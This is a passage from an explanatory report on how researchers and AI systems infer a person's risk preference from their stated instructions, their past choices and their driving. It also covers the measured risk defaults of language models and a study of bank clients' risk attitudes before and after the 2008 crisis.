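Ellis and Huang counted how many Allais-type patterns, from zero to four, each person showed in the first 13 choices. A quarter of people showed none, and 23% showed three or four. For people with none, their fitted model gives match rates of about 77% for instructions and 78% for choices, which is not a significant difference. For people with all four, the rates are about 61% and 68%.

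They suggest this is because these people have more to describe. Someone who follows expected utility theory needs to convey only how much each sum is worth to them, while someone who weights probabilities must also convey the weighting. Random error is another possible explanation, since a person who answered these questions by tossing a coin would show two of the four patterns on average and would be hard to predict from any evidence. Error alone does not explain why predictions from the instructions lost more accuracy than predictions from the choices, although people who choose carelessly may also write carelessly. Prospect theory, which allows for probability weighting, predicted the new choices about as well as the one-parameter model, which is some evidence against the idea that the choices conveyed a richer preference.

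The agent shown past choices predicted better for 46% of participants and the agent given instructions for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Thirteen questions per person are too few to establish from this split that some people are better at stating their preferences and others at showing them through choices. The agents disagreed about 25% of the new choices, or roughly three per person, and the agent shown past choices was right in about 57% of those disagreements. If that rate had been the same for every participant, luck would have produced a split of about 49%, 30% and 22%, close to the actual one.

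The same problem affects the finding that people could not tell which agent served them better. If luck largely determines which agent is more accurate over 13 questions, even someone with excellent self-knowledge would often pick the less accurate one. Excluding ties, 56% of people picked the more accurate agent, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Always handing over the choices would have been right for 62% of them. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. People who handed over their instructions expected the instructions to do better, but on average the choices did. People who handed over their choices were right about the direction but greatly overestimated the gap.

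### When instructions and choices conflict

A real assistant will often have both kinds of evidence. Ellis and Huang gave another agent both the choices and the instructions, and examined the cases where the two sources had led to different predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang noted in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper that the agent favoured the less accurate source.

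The paper links the difference between the models to training, suggesting that Anthropic's method gives priority to the user's stated goals in a way that OpenAI's method of learning from human ratings does not. This is conjecture, because the experiment did not vary the training and the two models differ in many other ways. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, have also superseded both, so the percentages may not describe the agents people use now. It probably remains true, as the experiment found, that two capable models can weigh the same kinds of evidence differently without the user having asked for either weighting.

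An agent may be right to follow the less accurate source. A person may write "avoid any chance of getting nothing" because they regret having taken such chances. An agent that obeyed this instruction would score badly if the person then took another such chance. The experiment treats the later choice as the truth about what the person wants, which is contestable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists which kind of preference should prevail among the unsolved problems of personalisation.

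### How far the result carries

The test was unusually well suited to learning from past choices. Two of the new lottery pairs were old pairs with the prizes multiplied by ten, and most of the others were slightly altered versions of old pairs. An agent shown past choices could do well by finding the most similar earlier question and copying the answer. The instructions had to be general, and participants had no chance to see how the agent interpreted them and make revisions.

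Decisions outside the laboratory rarely closely resemble earlier ones. Lottery tasks have low reliability and are poor predictors of how people handle risk in other areas of life, so 13 lottery choices would be a weak guide to how someone wants their pension invested. In an instruction, the person can at least mention the pension, and can also state what should happen if they lose their job, which a list of past choices can't show.

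The experiment took 27 minutes on average, too short for anyone's wealth, health or beliefs to change much, so it provides no evidence on whether choices or instructions go out of date faster. It shows only that a few informative choices are as useful as a short written description for predicting more choices of the same kind on the same day.

### Inferring a risk preference from who someone is

A system that has neither the user's past choices nor instructions may rely on a persona, a description of the user's age, sex, job and so on. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 400 invented personas and two small open models. When asked directly, one of the models, Llama 3 8B, classified 94.5% of the female personas and 24.5% of the male personas as risk averse. When asked to invest $10 for each persona, it put an average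 of $5.11 into shares for women and $6.33 for men. It also invested less for personas in their fifties than for those in their twenties.

The third task asked for certainty equivalents, which the researchers used to estimate the parameters of prospect theory. The differences almost disappeared. For example, the curvature parameter for gains was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. A model can therefore label a persona "risk averse" without that label affecting its choices between gambles.

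Liu and colleagues call the models' answers to the two simpler tasks reasonable because they match research that finds women and older people more cautious on average. But the personas were not based on real people, so there were no individual preferences to compare the answers with. A model that calls nearly all women risk averse treats a difference between averages as a rule about individuals. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of statements, one that suited the persona's risk preference and one that did not. This improved only the parameters concerned with losses. They chose the statements using labels from the first task, so the training partly taught the models to apply their own stereotypes more consistently.

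In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared AI predictions of people's lottery choices with their actual answers. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the age, sex, education, income and city of 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked them to predict each person's choices. Both models predicted more risk aversion than the people showed. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese produced larger errors than prompts in English, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. Both models are now old, but better reasoning would not supply the missing information, since people of the same age, sex and income can want very different amounts of risk.

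Giving a model more detail about a person does not guarantee predictions specific to that person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, and found that many models' answers stayed close to the population average. Such a model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about unusual people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports one consumer-choice experiment in which digital twins, models that simulate particular people, correctly predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices.

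### Learning from a few choices

Simulated customers allow a stricter test, because the researcher knows their exact preferences. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, invented customers who divide a budget between two assets, only one of which will pay out, with equal chances. Each customer values a division of the budget as

U = w × u(better outcome) + (1 − w) × u(worse outcome), where w = 1 / (2 + β)

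The utility function u has the constant-relative-risk-aversion form described earlier, and β measures disappointment aversion. When β is 0, both outcomes have equal weight, as in expected utility theory. When β is 0.5, the better outcome has a weight of 40%. For this even-chance gamble, w is the weight on the better outcome, as R(½) is in Buchak's theory.

In the April 2026 version of the study, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude saw between 0 and 125 of a customer's past choices and recommended how to divide money between assets at new prices. With no past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever had the highest average return. After seeing one choice, it sometimes copied the pattern so literally that it put nearly everything into the more expensive asset, which no sensible customer would want. After five, its recommendations came within 5% of the ideal for a typical customer. Similarly, two choices were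 enough in Ellis and Huang's study.

For that customer, 125 choices gave no further improvement. GPT-5 came closer to the right curvature but behaved as if β were zero, so it missed the extra weight the customer gave to the worse outcome. That is a serious error when advising on insurance or a risky portfolio. Claude learned both parameters across most of the range, and Gemini improved mainly for customers with strong disappointment aversion.

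Kim and colleagues also trained three conventional machine-learning methods on the same choices, and these improved more consistently than GPT-5 as the data grew. The data therefore contained information that GPT-5 failed to extract. A designer who has many of a person's past choices could estimate the risk preference with a conventional method and pass the result to the language model. However, the simulated customers never made mistakes, so all these methods would probably need more data to learn a real person's preference.

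### Getting a model to act on a risk preference

Even a correct estimate of a user's risk preference helps only if the model applies it to the right degree. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave small open models a 13-question investor questionnaire. One version of Llama 3.1 scored 25.6 with a neutral prompt, 42.2 when told to be aggressive and 14.7 when told to be cautious. Both instructions moved the score in the right direction, but the cautious one lowered it almost to the minimum of 13, which would not suit a user who wanted slightly less risk than average.

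Models can also apply an instruction about risk where it should make no difference. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) placed them in auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your risk preference. But models told to be risk averse bid further below that value than they had without the instruction, and Claude bid well above the value when told to seek risk.

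Further training gives finer control. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, one close to neutral and the other about half the model's original level. Its portfolio choices then matched the targets closely. But someone still has to supply the target, and Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) note in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that training a separate model for every user is expensive.

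When a model has little evidence about a user, its default determines how much risk it takes. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, with a nearly fourfold difference between the least and the most averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found many of them close to risk neutral. The models were offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, worth 10 on average. When GPT-5.6 chose for a human, its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it valued equally with the gamble, was 9.5 tokens, the same as when it chose for itself. Claude Opus 5's was 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a human, and Kimi K3's was 9.6 for itself and 7.8 for a human. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued an even chance of $100 at $36, which would be 7.2 tokens on this scale. Claude and Kimi were therefore closer to those students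 than GPT-5.6 was, though neither knew anything about the human they were choosing for.

Defaults also shift with the size of the stakes. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised a gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million, Claude Opus 5's risk premium rose from about 5% of that average to about 15%, and GPT-5.6's rose from zero to about 8%. An agent that a user has tried out with a small account may therefore invest a large one more cautiously, even under the same instructions.

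## Inferring a driver's risk preference from driving, and using it in new conditions

The lottery choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment had stated odds and prizes, but choices in driving do not. An observer can see that a driver keeps a long gap behind the car in front, but not how likely the driver thinks that car is to brake or how much the driver minds falling behind.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions maximise a given reward. The inverse version starts from the actions and looks for the reward or penalty that would make them sensible. Goals carry over to new situations better than habits do, so a system that has learned what a driver cares about can predict what they would do on a road where it has never seen them drive.

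### Caution mistaken for a different goal

Most of these methods assume that people are risk neutral and so choose the action with the best average outcome. If that assumption is wrong, the method can account for a person's caution only by changing the goal it infers for them.

Suppose hanging back causes a driver 2 units of annoyance. Following closely causes none unless the car in front brakes, when it causes 10. The chance of braking is 10%, so following closely causes 1 unit on average, and a risk-neutral driver would do it. This driver is cautious, gives the 10% chance the weight of a 30% chance, and hangs back. An observer who assumes the driver is risk-neutral, and who correctly puts the annoyance when the car in front brakes at 10, must conclude that hanging back causes less than 1 unit. Suppose the observer estimates 0.5.

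The error does no harm while conditions stay the same. But if the driver is then behind a car that cannot brake suddenly, on a stretch where catching up takes hard acceleration with a penalty of 1, the driver will catch up, because falling behind has a penalty of 2. The observer expects the driver to stay back, having concluded that the driver hardly minds falling behind.

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) developed a way to estimate a driver's goal and caution separately. Their method replaces the average cost with a risk measure, any rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The average and the worst possible cost are both risk measures, and most people presumably fall between them.

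### Coherent risk measures

Singh and colleagues consider only coherent risk measures, a class from finance defined by four axioms. If one action costs at least as much as another whatever happens, the measure must not rate it as less risky. Adding a fixed cost to every outcome must raise the risk by that amount. Doubling every cost must double the risk. The risk of two costs combined must be no greater than the sum of their separate risks, which reflects the idea that diversifying should not increase risk.

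The rule about doubling may not describe people accurately, since Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious when cash prizes grew twentyfold. The rule about fixed costs leads to a problem discussed below.

A theorem from 1999 gives these measures a simple interpretation. Every coherent risk measure can be written as

risk(Z) = the largest average of Z under any probabilities q in a set P

A person who follows such a measure acts as though the true probabilities could be anything in the set P, and judges each action by its average cost under the worst of them. Estimating someone's caution therefore means estimating P, because the person is risk neutral if P contains only the real probabilities and looks only at the worst outcome if P contains every possible assignment of probabilities.

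The best-known coherent measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost in the worst cases, with the user choosing what share of cases counts as the worst. If an action has a cost of 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02, its mean cost is 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.8. The worst tenth of cases are those with a cost of 10 or 100, so the CVaR for that tenth is 2.8 / 0.10 = 28.

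| Share of cases counted | Average cost in those cases |
|---|---|
| All | 2.8 |
| Worst half | 5.6 |
| Worst tenth | 28 |
| Worst twentieth | 46 |
| Worst fiftieth | 100 |

A driver who judges a risk by its average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes would accept any certain cost up to 28 to avoid this one, although its overall average cost is only 2.8. For this driver, the set P contains every probability distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as it really is. The worst of these distributions gives the cost of 100 a probability of 0.2 and the cost of 10 a probability of 0.8, so its average cost is also 28.

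Singh and colleagues did not assume that people follow CVaR or any other particular measure. They tried to estimate the set itself.

### How one action narrows the set

In the simplest version, the observer knows how bad each outcome is for the person but knows nothing about P. Every assignment of probabilities starts as a candidate, and each observed action eliminates some.

Suppose a driver chooses to leave a gap of d metres to the car in front. If that car holds its speed, the penalty is d², because a long gap means falling behind. If it brakes, the penalty is (10 − d)², because a short gap is dangerous. A driver who thinks the chance of braking is q and minimises the average penalty will leave a gap of 10q metres. An observer sees a gap of 4 metres, which would be the best choice if q were 40%.

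At 4 metres, the driver's loss is 16 if the other car holds its speed and 36 if it brakes, so the driver guards against braking. If the driver's set had included a 45% chance of braking, the driver would have left 4.5 metres. The observer can therefore rule out every probability above 40%, but can't tell from this action where the set's lower end is. The set could contain 40% alone or everything from 5% to 40%. To learn about the lower end, the observer needs a situation in which the driver loses more if the other car does *not* brake.

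The same principle applies with more than two outcomes, though the algebra is longer. Each observed action rules out every assignment of probabilities that would have made that action look too bad to choose. Singh and colleagues proved that the remaining set eventually predicts the person's actions exactly, provided the observer sees enough actions in enough different situations and the cost function has a suitable bowl shape. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, about 20 observed situations brought the estimate close to the true set.

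The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Since the estimated set can only shrink, one careless action could permanently remove part of the true set. The proof also assumes that the observer knows the costs. If the costs are unknown too, the equations contain only products of a cost weight and a probability, so a single action doesn't show whether a driver who brakes early weights a collision heavily or treats braking by the car in front as likely. Singh and colleagues could separate the two approximately in simulation, because the cost weights stay the same across outcomes while the probabilities do not, but they used 200 observed actions.

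### Ten drivers in a simulator

The exact method was too hard to compute for driving, where each decision depends on later ones, so Singh and colleagues used a statistical version that allows for mistakes. Like Holt and Laury's model of noise, it treats large mistakes as rarer than small ones. It finds the cost weights and the set of probabilities that make the observed driving most likely. The proof for the exact method does not apply to this version.

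Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with a probability of 30%, or changed lanes, with a probability of 10%. The experimenters told participants about the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each participant drove for about a minute to provide data for fitting the models and another minute to test them. The comparison model was a standard risk-neutral one with the same list of possible goals.

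The table shows how much the risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicting each driver's distance from the lead car and speed relative to it.

| Participant | Reduction in distance error | Reduction in speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | −0.3% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 13.0% |
| 7 | 3.9% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 10.5% |
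| 9 | 18.6% | 17.1% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 10.4% |

The average reduction was about 11% for both. These figures come from the separate test minute, which matters because a model with more adjustable parts will nearly always fit the data it was built on better. The results also follow a sensible pattern. The two models did equally well for Participant 4, who stayed about three car lengths behind and looked risk neutral. The gain was largest for Participant 2, who stayed about six lengths behind.

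The gain also came when prediction matters most, with the cars close together. When participant 2 got within four car lengths of the lead car, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of 89% to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model predicted paths that closed the gap further. The risk-sensitive model did worse at four points in the test, all with the cars five or six lengths apart. Singh and colleagues attributed these errors to slight overfitting.

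The estimated goals show what happens when a model cannot represent caution. The weights below are for participants 2 and 5. Each driver's weights add up to 1 when the two not shown, for sideways position and leaving the road, are included.

| What the driver wants to avoid | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
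|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Falling behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| A difference in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The risk-neutral model estimates that participant 5 hardly minds falling behind. Nobody knows the true weights, but the higher weight on staying close is more believable because the experimenters had told everyone to follow as closely as possible. For participant 2, the two models' estimates of the goals agree, but the risk-neutral model's predictions are much worse. Apparently that model could not reproduce this driver's caution with any choice of goals.

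### Belief or preference

The sets of probabilities are harder to interpret. Participant 2's set ranged from about a 50% to an 85% chance that the lead car would brake, when the real figure was 30%. Participant 2 may have been averse to risk, or may have believed that the car braked more than half the time, since participants had to guess the odds from a couple of minutes of driving. The method cannot distinguish these explanations, because a coherent risk measure represents a pessimistic belief and an aversion to risk in the same way. As with Kate's choice of restaurant, learning the real odds would change the driver's behaviour only if the cause was a mistaken belief.

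Participant 5's set is even stranger because it gives a very low probability to the lead car braking and a wide range of probabilities to it accelerating, yet this driver often braked early. Singh and colleagues interpret this as aversion to unknown odds. But it isn't obvious why uncertainty about whether a car will speed up would make anyone brake, so the set may be more a way to fit one minute of driving than a description of what the driver feared.

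The experiment also does not show how the estimates perform in new conditions, because the lead car's manoeuvres in the test minute came from the same set, with the same probabilities, as before. Singh and colleagues suggest that estimating goals and caution separately could help when one changes and the other does not, but they did not test this.

### A gamble with €1,000 in hand

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, instead describe caution with a utility function. In their opening example, a person who has already earned either €1,000 or nothing chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble if they already have €1,000 and to refuse it if they have nothing.

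A single utility function can produce both choices, even though the person's risk preference may seem to depend on the day. Suppose the gamble's chances are even and utility is the square root of total earnings (r = 0.5).

| Already earned | Utility with the sure €50 | Expected utility with the gamble | Choice | Risk premium of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | √50 = 7.07 | 0.5√150 = 6.12 | Sure €50 | €37.50 |
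| €1,000 | √1,050 = 32.40 | 0.5√1,150 + 0.5√1,000 = 32.77 | Gamble | €1.31 |

The curve is steep near zero and nearly straight around €1,000, so a gamble that is trivial around €1,000 is serious near zero. Time can work the same way. Someone with an hour to spare before a flight can risk the faster road that sometimes jams, but someone with ten minutes may not be able to.

If a system that watches a person over time records only the choice and the odds, it will infer a contradiction or a change of mind where there is neither. It also needs to record what the person already had. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods cannot use that information, because they assume that people in the same situation always act the same way, however they got there. A coherent risk measure cannot reproduce the example either, because adding €1,000 to every outcome changes the risk of both options by the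 same amount and leaves the comparison between them unchanged.

The explanation depends on what counts as "already earned". If the person also has €20,000 in the bank and thinks about total wealth, the square root curve gives the gamble a risk premium of about seven cents either way, and the person should always take it. The example works only if people ignore their savings and consider just what they have earned in the task. Many people probably do, but a system then has to find out which sums a person counts together. A fixed function also cannot explain every change, since some bank clients became more cautious after the 2008 financial crisis without having lost money.

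### Many utility functions fit the same choices

In Lazzati and Metelli's model, a person chooses actions to maximise

the average of U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

where the r's are the rewards from each of H steps and U is the person's utility function. They assume that the observer knows the rewards, the odds and exactly what the person does, and that the person makes no mistakes. The only unknown is U. Even under these generous conditions, they prove that the behaviour generally does not determine it.

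One of their proofs uses a choice between two gambles, given here with their unit of reward taken as €100. The first gives equal chances of €0, €25, €75 and €100, and the second gives equal chances of €25 and €75. Both average €50, and the person takes the first. Two candidate utility functions both give €0 a utility of 0, €25 a utility of 0.01 and €100 a utility of 1.99, but €75 has a utility of 0.02 under function A and 0.99 under function B.

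| Gamble | Expected utility under A | Expected utility under B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of €0, €25, €75 and €100 (chosen) | 0.505 | 0.748 |
| Even chance of €25 or €75 (rejected) | 0.015 | 0.500 |
| 30% chance of €100, otherwise nothing (new) | 0.597 | 0.597 |

Both functions explain the observed choice. When the odds change, the new gamble in the last row replaces the rejected one. Someone with function A switches to the new gamble, while someone with function B stays with the original choice. A system that had picked the wrong function would choose wrongly the first time conditions changed, even though that function matched everything the person had done before.

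The functions in this example are extreme, since A gives €75 almost no value compared with €100, but a small difference can be enough. In Lazzati and Metelli's second example, the odds stay the same and the rewards change. Two functions that differ only in whether they value a certain payoff at 0.9 or 0.8 both fit the original choice but lead to opposite choices after the change. Lazzati and Metelli also show that a plan can be nearly ideal under one fitting function and far from ideal under another, so the ambiguity affects systems that act for a person as well as those that predict the person's choices.

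All this assumes we already know how much the driver values speed, comfort and safety. In practice, a car would have to estimate those values along with U, a harder problem that Lazzati and Metelli leave for later work.

### Why several environments help

Each observed choice puts a limit on U, and choices in different environments put limits in different places. In the example above, the original choice implies that the utilities of €25 and €75 add up to no more than the utility of €100. Suppose that the observer also sees the new choice, and the person stays with the four-way gamble. That implies

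¼ × [U(25) + U(75) + U(100)] ≥ 0.3 × U(100)

which simplifies to U(25) + U(75) ≥ 0.2 × U(100). Function A fails this test and drops out. The sum now has to lie between 20% and 100% of U(100), and further gambles would narrow the range. The ten rows of the Holt and Laury list do the same job, with each row setting a new limit on r.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer could rule out all but one utility function by seeing the person's optimal behaviour under every possible set of odds and rewards. No real observer will see that much, but an hour of driving in varied conditions should reveal more about a driver's caution than ten hours on the same commute, because a repeated choice only rules out the same functions again.

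The argument holds only if one utility function governs every environment, but the research on measures of risk preference found only weak agreement between domains. Observations of driving in rain, at night and in heavy traffic are probably safe to combine. Adding the driver's investment choices could produce a function that fits neither their driving nor their investing.

Lazzati and Metelli offer two algorithms for finite data. The first, CATY-UL, tests a candidate utility function. It calculates how much expected utility the person would have given up in each environment if the candidate were their true function, adds up these losses, and accepts the candidate if the sum is small. The second, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a function that passes this test. It starts from a guess, works out the best plan under that guess, and compares the totals the plan would produce with the totals the person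 reached. It raises the utility of totals the person reached more often than the plan would, lowers the utility of those reached less often, adjusts the function so that a higher total never has lower utility, and repeats.

Running the first algorithm on many candidates shows how wide the ambiguity is. The second algorithm returns a single answer, which can look more certain than it is. When Lazzati and Metelli ran it on one person's choices from three different starting guesses, it produced curves with similar shapes but in different positions.

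### A test with 15 people

The data came from 15 members of a laboratory, who described how they would play a five-move game. The game has four levels, and players start on the second. On each move they can play safe, take a risk or try to climb. The safe move pays €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. The risky move pays twice as much but has a one-in-five chance of dropping the player a level, except at the bottom. Trying to climb pays nothing and succeeds one time in three. Lazzati and Metelli asked each person what they would do at different levels and stages, with different sums already earned.

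Ten of the 15 players changed their move depending on how much they had earned, even in a game this short. This supports the idea behind the €1,000 example, and a method that ignored earnings would have misdescribed most of the players.

The researchers then compared four utility functions. For each one, they calculated how far the person's plan fell short of the best plan available to someone with that function.

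| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root of earnings (risk averse) | 13% |
| The person's own, from direct questions | 22% |
| Earnings themselves (risk neutral) | 28% |
| Square of earnings (risk seeking) | 45% |

Lazzati and Metelli take this as evidence that a risk-averse function describes the players better than a risk-neutral one. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because taking a square root shrinks differences and squaring enlarges them. A plan that always earned 28% less than the best plan would fall short by 15% under the square root and 48% under the square, close to the pattern in the table. The players may well have been risk averse, but imperfect play alone would produce much the same averages.

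For the second row, the researchers asked each person eight questions of the form "what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good to you as a certain €300?" and built a utility function from the answers. For 12 of the 15 people, this personal function fitted the game worse than the same square root applied to everyone. The shrinking effect may partly explain this too. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply a preference about single gambles throughout a game of five moves, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. For one participant, though, the personal function fitted far better, with a shortfall of 2% against 25% for the square root.

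The ambiguity also arises with real people. All four functions fitted the choices of two of the participants to within about 1%, so an observer who watched either of them play the entire game could not tell whether the player was averse to risk, indifferent to it or fond of it.

### Methods that avoid the question

Some newer methods handle risk without inferring the person's risk preference, for example by assuming it. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) estimate both the average reward from each action and how much that reward varies, but they choose the risk measure in advance. In most experiments, it is the average of the worst 5% of cases.

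In one test, a simulated agent trained to avoid risk chose a goal with a reliable reward over one with a highly variable reward in nine of ten runs. From those ten runs, the method inferred that both goals were valuable and that one had a variable reward. An older method that considers only average rewards missed the variability. In simulated robot tasks with rare, heavy penalties, Wu and colleagues' method performed nearly as well as the experts it had learned from. On a task with a running robot, it scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for simply copying the expert's actions.

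The method can treat avoidance as evidence of variable rewards only because it assumes that the agent dislikes variability. If it assumed risk neutrality, it would have to treat the same avoidance as evidence of low rewards. Wu and colleagues report that the exact risk measure matters little as long as it is not too far from the expert's preference. A human driver's preference is unknown, and they list learning it from behaviour as future work.

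A system can also copy the person's pattern of results without explaining it. Earlier methods of this kind matched the person's average result and their CVaR at one level, but very different patterns can share both figures. The action described earlier, with costs of 0, 10 and 100, averages 2.8 overall and 28 in the worst tenth of cases. So does an action that costs 28 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. A system that matched only these two figures could replace an occasional dent with a small chance of a wreck.

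Lazzati and Metelli's *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) therefore proposes matching the entire distribution of results. To measure the mismatch, it sorts each of the two sets of results from best to worst and averages the gaps between corresponding results. The average gap for the two actions above is 2.88, although their means and their worst tenths are identical. The simpler of the paper's two main algorithms counts how often the person took each action, given the situation and the approximate reward they had already collected, and then acts with the same frequencies.

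Copying the distribution of a driver's results avoids having to choose between utility functions that fit equally well, but it defeats most of the purpose of inverse reinforcement learning. The distribution on dry roads doesn't show what the driver would accept on ice, where the same distribution may be impossible to achieve. To infer that, a system needs some explanation of why the driver behaved as they did.

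### Separating goals from errors

Observing a person in more environments narrows the choice of utility functions only if the person acts well on the one they have. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. It treats behaviour as the result of a goal and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the person's goal into actions, mistakes included. It proves that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

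A driver who always keeps a long gap to the car ahead may be good at planning and want to avoid a crash. The driver may instead want a crash but reliably do the opposite of what would cause one, or have no goal and follow a fixed rule. The idea that the driver wants a crash is absurd, but it fits every observation as well as the first explanation does, and it will still do so on every new road.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones, because some of them are about as simple as any explanation can be. "Does the opposite of what they want" takes hardly more words than "does what they want". A realistic account, in which people mostly pursue their goals but misjudge small probabilities, get tired and lose patience, is considerably more complicated.

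The problem hardly matters for predicting other drivers, since all these explanations predict the same behaviour. It matters when the system acts for the person, because it then has to pursue the person's goal without copying their errors. For example, a driver who follows very closely in the rain may accept the danger to save time, or may not realise how much longer a car takes to stop on a wet road. The short gap reflects their risk preference only if they understand the danger. If they have misjudged it, they would want a longer gap than any they have ever left.

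Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a preference from a mistake, so each method above relies on an assumption about mistakes. Singh and colleagues assume that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare, so their method treats a consistent mistake as a preference. Lazzati and Metelli assume no mistakes in their proofs, though their algorithms tolerate small ones. They also describe work by Shah and colleagues (2019), who tried to learn people's typical errors from data with a neural network. This approach needs many observations, often from several environments, and does not produce a simple utility function that a system could apply elsewhere.

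A car can learn some of what it needs to know more easily by asking the driver questions, such as how often they expect the vehicle in front to brake. If the answer is far too high, the car could give the real figure and see whether the driver then follows more closely. This would separate the driver's beliefs from their risk preferences, which observation alone cannot do. Lazzati and Metelli also mention a method by Cheng and colleagues (2023) that designs the next situations to observe a person in so as to narrow the range of possible risk preferences. This method would suit a simulator or a questionnaire better than a road, because nobody should create a hazard to see how a driver reacts.

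To learn from a driver's answers, the car also has to assume that the driver understood the question and knows their own preferences, and the evidence on self-descriptions suggests that this is only partly true. But the errors in what people say about their driving are probably different from the errors in how they drive, so the car has better grounds for acting on an estimate when a driver's answers and driving agree than it would have from either alone. If they disagree, as when a driver asks for a safe distance but leaves a short one, the car most needs to ask again about that preference.

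## Bank clients before and after the 2008 financial crisis

The methods for learning from driving assume that a driver's risk preference stays the same while the system collects data. Over months or years it may change, and a crisis seems a likely time for that to happen. Researchers seldom have the pre-crisis measurements they need to check this, but an Italian bank had asked its clients about risk in the summer of 2007.

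*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) reports a second survey of the same clients in June 2009, nine months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Of the 1,686 people in the first survey, 666 answered the second. Their 2007 answers and their holdings in both years were close to those of the people who dropped out. The bank also supplied monthly records of what clients held, bought and sold.

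### How much the answers changed

Clients answered the same two questions about risk in both surveys. In the first, they chose among four combinations of risk and return, from very high risk with a very high return to no risk with a low return. The second was hypothetical, with no money paid out. Clients imagined a room with two doors, one hiding €10,000 and the other nothing. They could instead leave by a service door with a sure sum, which the interviewer raised in steps from €100 until they accepted.

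The share of clients who wanted no risk rose from 16% to 43%. In the paper's tables, the median risk premium on the two doors rose from €1,000 to €3,500. The mean rose from €792 to €2,215. The paper's introduction gives the rise in the risk premium as €1,000 to €2,500, but €2,500 appears to be the size of the increase. The counts of individual answers in the study's *Data Appendix* agree with the tables and also show how differently individual clients' answers changed.

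| Change from 2007 to 2009 | Four-level question | Two doors |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 46% | 55% |
| Same answer | 44% | 18% |
| Less cautious | 10% | 27% |
| Correlation between the two years' answers | 0.35 | 0.14 |

More than a quarter of clients became less cautious about the doors during the worst financial crisis in decades. Many of these changes were probably noise, as research on test-retest stability suggests. Changes in clients' answers to one question were also only weakly correlated with changes in their answers to the other (0.12). When interviewers asked directly, 53% of clients said they had become more cautious about investing, but what clients said was also only weakly related to how their answers had changed.

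Part of the average change may come from the method, because the bank's interviewers met clients in person in 2007 and telephoned them in 2009. Clients could end the question about the doors immediately by accepting the first offer of €100, and the share who did so rose from 15% to 28%. Some may have accepted out of fear, and others to shorten the call.

The trading records are some evidence that the change was real. According to the introduction, clients whose risk aversion rose were four times as likely to sell shares at the worst point of the crisis, but the table of trades shows a smaller gap. From October 2008 to April 2009, clients who had become more cautious on the four-level question sold a net 5.2% of their risky assets a month, compared with 2.1% for the others. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Before the collapse, the two groups had sold at almost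 the same rate.

### Lost wealth, insecure income and changed beliefs

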